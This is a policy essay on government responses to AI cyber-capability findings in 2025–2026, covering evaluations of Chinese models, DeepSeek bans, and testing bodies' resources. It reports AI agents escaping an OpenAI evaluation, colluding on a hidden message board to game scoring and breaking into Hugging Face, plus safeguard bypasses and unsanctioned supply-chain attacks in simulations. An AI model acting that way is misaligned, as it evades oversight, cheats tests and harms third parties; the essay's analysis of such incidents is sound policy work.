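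The cyber result is the weaker part of the evaluation for anyone worried about cyberattacks. It came from a single benchmark, and CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of V4 Pro's score statistically. CAISI also capped each attempt at a million tokens, weighted by type, while UK AISI allows 100 million on its ranges. Using the same cap for every model keeps the ranking fair, but a low cap can badly understate what a patient attacker could get from any of them. An average across mathematics, science and code is also a poor measure of danger. UK AISI, which tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks alone, put the gap at four to seven months.

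#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The test of Kimi K3 shows that testing bodies can publish results within a week of a model's release. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished it once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The two institutes called the results preliminary and based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

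The governments therefore had a usable answer before the weights were due, but neither Washington nor London could have blocked their release, because only Beijing had that power over a Chinese developer. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios, Kimi K3's release and some staff changes in the White House strengthened officials who wanted tighter restrictions, although the government's own test had found the model well behind.

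On 14 August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, as Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own.

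Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the study's claim that Anthropic's own safeguards withstood the same techniques. But CAISI had reached its conclusion about the model's cyber ability twelve days earlier, and Z.ai had itself advertised the danger. This finding was the least contested of the period. By September, people could download for free a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

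#### The restrictions that followed

Governments began restricting DeepSeek before CAISI had tested its models. The Pentagon's information systems agency blocked it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February. Their concerns were data collection and leaks.

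The main US order had the same basis. In summer 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* says 26 June. The department published the order on 20 October. It cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects, the chance that staff would type sensitive information into it, and security flaws in its iPhone app. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons.

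These reasons apply well to DeepSeek's own app but much less well to its open weights, which an agency can run on its own computers without sending anything to China. The civilian order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek, and CAISI's findings about hijacked agents would have been a better argument for that part. The order does nothing about attackers, because it does not bind private users in the United States, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out, or criminals abroad. It also names only DeepSeek, although by October the strongest evidence of danger concerned GLM-5.3.

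Harsher measures stalled. In 2025, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing the companies might not have helped much, since Z.ai was already on the list and later produced GLM-5.3.

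By mid-October the United States still had no general ban on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals before Congress, one to bar federal agencies from using Chinese models and the other to bar the Pentagon from using models derived from them. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that on 20 November two Republican committee chairmen also urged keeping the models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

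The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If that is right, the damage came from a model family that CAISI had measured as months behind the frontier. A cheap model with weak safeguards may still be dangerous to many targets. The breaches cannot have prompted the civilian ban, because the department had signed it at least two months earlier.

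### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody disputes that this happened, but people disagree about why the models did it and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

In its preliminary account, OpenAI said the models had obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. METR investigated, and in August it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers, so moving the answer key somewhere safer would not remove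 that motive.

The more important question is whether OpenAI had been warned. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the attack. OpenAI discovered this when the activity caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their channel, which they later used during the break-in. If the timeline is accurate, OpenAI had seen a smaller version of the same failure and treated it as a bug. The outage therefore looks more like a warning than the break-in, which the company has called a "warning shot".

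California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly 17 weeks after the disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The earlier outage could be important evidence for that claim, though OpenAI can answer that an agent misusing a shared internal system is very different from one attacking another company.

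The European Commission moved at about the same pace. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI law. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not cover these incidents, the only kind in which the danger was plainly real.

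Two US federal initiatives, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force, followed in the autumn. GLM-5.3 had also appeared by then, so the timing alone cannot show that the break-in prompted either initiative.

Elected politicians may add to the pressure on developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau and colleagues expect the states to move faster than Congress.

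### What best predicts the response

The table compares these cases with the June restriction. It lists DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 separately because the government treated them differently. The entries for evidence and ease of acting are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with one or two.

| Case | Public evidence of danger | Visible incident | Developer's standing in Washington | How easily officials could act | Main response and timing |
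|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Strong for weakly defended networks | None | Poor, but improving | Easily; Anthropic had already limited access | UK test within the month; voluntary US order after 8 weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weak | None | Poor | Easily, by letter | Shutdown about a day after Amazon's warning, for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Little | None | Better than Anthropic's | Easily, by request | Limited release for some weeks |
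| DeepSeek models | Moderate, mostly about safeguards | Korean bank breaches, after the US order | Very poor | Easily for agencies' own purchases | First blocks in January 2025; civilian ban in summer 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Strong | None known | Very poor | Hardly at all once the weights were public | Proposals in Congress; House report 9 weeks after CAISI's finding |
| Hugging Face break-in | Strong | Yes | Better than Anthropic's | Slowly, through courts and regulators | California lawsuit after 17 weeks; EU investigations planned |

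The strength of the evidence is a poor predictor of how governments responded. The quickest and harshest response, to Fable, followed some of the weakest public evidence, though officials may also have had secret evidence. The finding about GLM-5.3, which almost nobody disputed, led mainly to proposals. A fast response to weak evidence can be sensible when the step is reversible, so this pattern does not by itself show that the government was careless.

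A visible incident seems to affect which institutions respond. After the break-in, California could go to court over a specific event with an identifiable victim, which it could not have done over a test score. But the response was slow, and the South Korean breaches had produced no comparable effect in Washington by late November.

A developer's standing with the administration explains quite well why Anthropic got an order in June and OpenAI got a request, within three weeks of each other. However, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and may simply have agreed sooner. Standing explains other cases less well. Anthropic's relations with the administration were also poor in April, when Mythos Preview led only to a voluntary scheme, and Chinese developers had the worst standing of all but lost little more than government customers.

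The burden of acting best explains these responses, provided that it means the burden on the officials who decide. Lutnick could switch off Fable with one letter and no interagency review, even though hundreds of millions of people lost access. Agencies could easily stop buying DeepSeek, but putting it on the Entity List risked a dispute with China. Nobody outside China had an easy way to stop GLM-5.3. If this pattern held up, it would be uncomfortable, because it would mean that governments act where it is easy for them rather than where it would prevent the most harm.

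The explanation based on "cost to officials" may well be wrong. The term is so flexible that it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever a government did must have been easy for officials. It also fails to explain why officials did not restrict Mythos Preview in April, when they could have done so by letter just as easily. Something else must account for the difference, perhaps Amazon's warning or Anthropic's having put Fable on general sale.

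Six cases could not settle the question even if one explanation fitted all of them. If three cases had led to tough responses and three to mild ones, an irrelevant factor present in three of the six would match the tough responses perfectly 5% of the time by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six. With four such factors, the chance of at least one match is about 19%. The cases are not independent, since one administration handled most of them within a few months and the outcome for Fable probably affected the one for GPT-5.6. The sample also leaves out findings that governments quietly ignored, which seldom make the news.

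A better test would be a case where the explanations predict different responses, such as an equally ambiguous jailbreak reported in a hosted model from an American company on good terms with the White House. The government could act against that model as easily as it could against Fable. An order to shut the model down would support ease of action as the explanation, while a private phone call to the company would support the company's standing with the White House.

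## How opponents of action use disagreement and uncertainty

In the cases of 2025 and 2026, governments acted most readily when it was easy for the officials in charge. A public dispute over the evidence makes acting harder, so anyone who opposes a restriction has a reason to prolong the dispute. But people who raise doubts are often sincere and sometimes right. The Energy Department, for example, was right to doubt the claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes, though its doubts were inconvenient for people who wanted to act.

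### Asking for proof of harm before any rule

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Much of the debate was about whether to regulate a harm that had not yet happened. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects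 these statements and similar ones from academics and investors.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made the best version of the demand for evidence in a 2024 article. They asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", which is consistent with setting higher action thresholds for burdensome steps.

Lofgren's version is weaker because it requires harm that has already occurred. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to supply evidence before anyone is hurt, and a government that insists on casualties would ignore that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of what people will do with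 a new AI model.

### Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety

The Lofgren letter also conceded that the risks might justify the precautions in SB 1047, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". This claim is stronger than saying that evidence is missing, and supporting it would require studies likely to detect the danger if it existed. The human studies of biological uplift available by then covered only planning on paper and finding information.

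David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made a similar claim on a podcast in May 2025. He accepted that some worries about AI were legitimate, but said people were hyping them to a level that "there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that quotes him at length. The test scores that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that month were evidence, though well short of proof.

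A good record can also be weak evidence of safety. Casper and his colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. If every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

Null results are still evidence. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, though small, was strong evidence against the large effect that experts had predicted. Dismissing every null result makes a warning impossible to disprove. An official who cites a null result fairly will also say how large an effect the study could have missed.

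### Quoting one dissenter against many

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. Two days later President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was recording a podcast and put the president on speaker. The two men agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

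A lone dissenter can be right, as the State Department's intelligence bureau was about Iraq's nuclear programme. The majority's agreement may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, so his agreement was not based on new tests, and both men were reacting to some of the same incidents.

How much weight a dissent deserves depends on what the dissenter knows and whether anyone can check the reasoning. The State Department's analysts gave specific reasons for their doubts. Huang knows a great deal about chips, but he has no obvious advantage in judging what unreleased models can do. His company would also lose chip sales in a slowdown, and share prices slipped that morning on the prospect of one. It is also unclear whether he opposes oversight, since AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists him among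 the executives who signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump later that month.

### Saying that weaker models can do the same

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not write new rules for AI until they understood its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Anthropic, which warns about AI in general, used a narrower form of the argument in June 2026 when a government restricted its model Claude Fable 5. It showed that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

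The argument about marginal risk is often right, because restricting one model does little if attackers can switch to another. Bommasani and his colleagues also recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk.

The baseline rises with each release, which can hide a large increase in risk. If eight models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but together they more than double the chance. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines.

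Casado's demand has another weakness. Measuring marginal risk requires access to models and to data on how people use them, and developers control both. If a government must have the measurements before it makes rules, it can't first require developers to provide that access and data.

### Calling a warning a hoax, marketing or regulatory capture

On the day he phoned Huang, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a hoax. It is reasonable to doubt the first two, which are predictions that no test has confirmed. But "all other things bad" would include cyberattacks by AI agents, and one had happened two months earlier, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

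Trump also claimed credit that day for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes sense only if the danger is real. Despite the "hoax" language, his administration reached the voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

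In October 2025, Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan for binding rules, including outside audits, on 30 November 2026. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

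The argument about fixed costs is the strongest part of his case. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $20 million in revenue would close. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. An exemption would therefore leave some danger in place, and lawmakers would have to decide how much to accept.

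However, the charge of capture is about who would gain from a rule, and a company can gain from a rule against a real danger, as makers of fire doors do from fire codes. Trump's objection was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two objections conflict, because the same rules can't both ruin the large developers and protect them from competition.

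Sacks also wrote in September that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That is probably true, but it makes the warning more believable, because a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over an attack it thinks will never happen.

His other challenge was that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. The companies' best answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so they want a common rule. This does not excuse them from precautions that would lose them little ground. Amodei said that Anthropic would not wait for a law before letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and in November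 he announced that it had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

A six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, though a cynic could call it an easy way to get publicity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, a column for the news site Semafor, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and Clark were not faking. Sacks, by contrast, has suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which helped to start the September debate, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. This would be very hard to disprove, but the researcher's concerns could be correct even if Sacks were right, and Amodei could be entirely sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

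### Saying that a rival country will not wait

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September 2026 that "if Congress just races in" to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." Sacks had made a similar argument in August about a proposed body to test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and noted that federal regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products.

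This argument is strong against long delays. CAISI's estimates have put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. If the lead is six months, a 90-day pause could use up half of it, and a second could use up the rest. Chinese developers also publish their weights, so a restriction that binds only American companies may do little to keep a dangerous ability from attackers.

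The argument is much weaker against testing. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, so an evaluation need not take months. A lead over China also does not protect a country from its own models, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Opponents can also make the argument about competition with China whatever the evidence shows. They can say that the United States must protect its lead if China is far behind, and that it cannot risk a pause if China is close. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus objected that Sacks used a CAISI report to argue for light regulation. Marcus denied that too much regulation explained why China was catching up, though he did not doubt the report itself. He seems right, since the United States had few binding rules on frontier models. Anyone who takes the race seriously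 should be able to say how large a lead would make a short pause acceptable.

### Tobacco, oil and the case for gathering evidence

Casper and his colleagues argue that calls for more evidence are an established way of delaying regulation. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the Lofgren letter.

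Tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking and funded organisations that called for more studies, even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." ExxonMobil called global warming projections speculative, but a later assessment that Bommasani and his colleagues cite found that the company's own researchers had modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy.

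Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence on AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and people with a stake in the outcome do much of the research. Five of the seventeen researchers who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024 had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose.

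Casper and his colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and his colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

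This is a good argument for process rules, but the comparison with tobacco proves less than it seems to. Honest and dishonest sceptics both say that the evidence is insufficient, so you can't tell them apart by that claim. The tobacco and oil companies were at fault because they privately knew better, and Casper and his colleagues offer no sign that Lofgren did. They also chose disputes in which the doubters turned out to be wrong, but the people who asked for more time and more inspections in Iraq in early 2003 were right.

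The roles have also partly changed since they wrote. Tobacco companies denied the danger of their products, but by autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies were warning about theirs and the president was denying it. The closest AI equivalent to the tobacco companies would be a developer that hid alarming results. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. The public learned of this belief mainly from reporters, which supports the case for making companies disclose what they know.

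Casper and his colleagues also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from process rules "practically negligible" beside the long list of large-scale risks from AI. But the paperwork should be weighed against only the part of those risks that it would remove. That part may be small, since a register of models, for example, prevents attacks only if someone uses it to make decisions.

### The damage that early rules can do

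Rules based on little evidence can fail to achieve their purpose. SB 1047's training-cost threshold would soon have become outdated, as rules based on computing power did. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 probably failed to achieve their purpose too.

A weak early rule can also block a better one. In 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger one, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. Bommasani and his colleagues draw a different lesson from the early internet. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and their choices left security flaws that are still expensive today. They conclude that governments should act while the technology is young, though a poor rule may be just as hard to remove as a poor design.

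Their report takes a position between Casper's and Lofgren's. Newsom asked for it in the month of his veto, and it came out in June 2025. It accepts tests, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. It favours public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, but takes no side on particular bills. It also warns against burdens that favour large companies, which is close to Sacks's later complaint.

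The most useful part of the report lists what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google had reported that a model passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4. All of this evidence came from the developers and none of it proved harm, but evidence of this kind was scarce when Lofgren wrote. The report gives governments good reasons to take steps that impose little burden, but leaves open how much evidence would justify more burdensome ones.

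### What dissent does to public support

Opponents of a policy may be able to weaken support for it just by showing that experts disagree. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans. They varied what participants heard about how much scientists agreed on an environmental problem, then measured support for dealing with it. Even modest dissent, such as 80% agreement instead of 98%, reduced support. Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the debate, which suggests that they had assumed scientists were nearly unanimous.

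Some of this reaction is reasonable, because a problem that 80% of experts believe in is less certain than one that 98% believe in. But treating 80% as too uncertain to act on is a mistake, since most serious dangers warrant action at far lower levels of agreement.

Other experiments suggest that the effect on support for action is small. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two online experiments in which some Americans saw misinformation about climate science. In the larger one, with 755 people, those who saw it thought that 63% of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, compared with 72% among the others. Their support for action was only slightly lower, at 5.24 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale. In the smaller one, 207 people first learned that 97% of climate scientists agree, and a week later half of them saw a debunked petition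 signed by supposed sceptics. That half estimated agreement at 83%, and the other half at 90%. The difference in support, 5.91 against 6.08, could have been chance.

Researchers who tried the reverse, telling people that scientists agree, have found mixed results. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) concluded from an experiment with 1,104 people that perceiving more agreement among scientists makes people more likely to believe in climate change. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports a short-term change in beliefs, but no increase in support for policy or in donations. A study of vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, found that people who perceive more agreement among scientists tend to support vaccination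 more, but found no evidence that the perception causes the support.

These results may not fully apply to AI. Many people have already heard experts disagree about it, so one more dissenter may have little effect. Officials could also react differently from the public. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment at the National War College, disagreement among analysts made officials more willing to delay even when further study was unlikely to help. If that holds for AI, a well-publicised dispute may do more to delay government decisions than to change public opinion.

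### How advocates of action misuse uncertainty

People who want action can also misuse uncertainty, usually by leaving out the caveats, as officials did with the intelligence on Iraq. AP reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. The same article quotes someone as saying that the companies are telling everyone there is "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed in building superintelligence. This may refer to alarming statements by other executives. If it is a paraphrase of Amodei's estimate, it is wrong, because a future can go very badly without killing everyone.

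Even careful writers can make a test result sound broader than it is. Bommasani and his colleagues state that OpenAI's o3 model "outperforms 94% of expert virologists", but the comparison comes from a written test about laboratory problems. A reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the model was better at virology than nearly all virologists.

VandeHei and Allen exaggerated when they wrote that the leading AI companies were "begging to be slowed down or stopped". Amodei and OpenAI's founders did ask for strict limits. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom VandeHei and Allen include, had endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI and said he looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right".

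As people repeat a worst case, they can also start to treat it as a forecast. In September Amodei wrote of his "worry" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with great damage if there were no guardrails. He didn't give a probability, such as 5% or 30%, which would have let people judge him fairly. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, critics will probably call it a failed prediction, and the next warning will be less persuasive.

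### Telling honest dissent from delay

Asking what evidence would change someone's mind also helps here, provided that people can obtain that evidence before the harm occurs. A critic who would be convinced only by mass casualties has answered the question, but by that standard every warning would be useless.

It is also a sign of good faith when critics help produce the evidence they ask for and accept it when it arrives. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence and commissioned a report the same month. Its lead writers included Bommasani, who had called for a high standard of evidence in 2024, and its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, one of the five researchers with undisclosed ties. They reported that the evidence of danger had grown. This suggests that Casper and his colleagues were too quick to read Bommasani and Li's 2024 article as a delaying tactic, although the failure to disclose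 the ties was still wrong.

Someone who says the evidence is too thin but rejects every way of improving it probably does not want the answer. Opposing a particular test does not prove bad faith, because the test may be slow or expensive. Sacks is hard to judge by this standard, because he opposed testing before release but also admitted to the developers in September, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Given that admission, he could reasonably support letting an independent body look.

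Critics should also hold their own predictions to the standard they set for others. A legislator who wants scientific proof that a model is dangerous should also want some evidence for Johnson's unqualified claim that rushed regulation would lose the race to China.

These questions apply equally to those who issue warnings, including Anthropic, whose critics still don't know what biology result would cross its higher threshold. Motives matter most when an official has to take someone's word. If the official can check the claim, as with the cost of complying with an audit, it matters little whether the person who raised it was hoping for delay.

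## Who tests, who decides and who sees the results

A public testing body lets officials check claims about a model instead of having to trust whoever made them. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain run similar tests, sometimes jointly, and neither can order a company to do anything. Yet by autumn 2026, of the two, only UK AISI was publishing unwelcome findings about American models.

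Five features of a testing body affect what a government does with a disputed result: its access to models, its staff and money, its legal standing, its independence from political leaders, and whether it publishes. Several of these changed for CAISI during 2026.

### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April the White House made CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, resign four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

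On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, White House officials had CAISI take down the announcement, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the NSA the leading role in judging models' cyber abilities. Within days, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order told a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI also argued for preserving CAISI's power, and it had an interest in doing so, since security officials might be quicker than CAISI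 to delay a release.

CAISI kept testing models but played only a marginal part in the decision on Fable 5. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI was missing from the list of participants. Fall resigned that month. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it still had not, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was filling in.

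After Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times. On 8 November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

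The new name matters little, but the turnover in leadership probably matters more, because a body that has had three leaders since April will find it hard to win an argument with a Treasury secretary.

### Access to models

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. UK AISI has similar arrangements and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did.

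The questions a tester can answer depend on their access, since someone who has only the public version of a model like Fable is mostly testing its filters. A test can inform a decision to hold a model back only if it happens before release.

Testers need no permission to examine models whose weights are public, which may be one reason CAISI's published assessments are mostly about Chinese models. For closed models, both bodies depend on the developer's consent, and the risk of losing access gives them a reason to avoid offending the developer.

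UK AISI seems willing to criticise developers publicly. In February it published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.) Voluntary access is evidently compatible with such criticism, at least while developers think refusing a test would hurt their reputation more than failing it.

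### Staff and money

Press reports differ on how CAISI's budget compares with UK AISI's. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding.

Britain's AI institute can be said to have eight times CAISI's funding or almost six times, depending on which figures are compared. CAISI's regular appropriation is $10 million, but Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings this year's total to $15 million. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, lists £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the same four-year total, £240 million. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times CAISI's regular appropriation,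 and £66 million is $88 million, or almost six times CAISI's $15 million total. Comparing this year's £60 million with that $15 million gives a ratio of a little over five.

None of these ratios compares what the two governments spend on testing AI, because the NSA's spending on it is not public and UK AISI uses part of its budget to fund outside research. The staff figures are even less precise. Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and AI Directory's *uk ai security institute model for government ai testing* reports the institute's own figure of over 100 technical staff.

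The amount an evaluator spends on computing power can directly change a result. AISI found that letting AI agents use more of it changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the most advanced systems appear to improve. AISI's cap on cyber ranges is far higher than the one CAISI set for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

MCNAIR estimates a price of about $50 per million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at UK AISI's cap of 100 million tokens each would cost $50,000 for one model on one range. Testing 40 models on two ranges each would cost $4 million, or 40% of CAISI's appropriation. Actual prices vary a lot, and developers may give testers free computing time, but accepting it would make the testers more dependent on them. A poorly funded body is therefore likely to run shorter tests, which tend to miss dangers.

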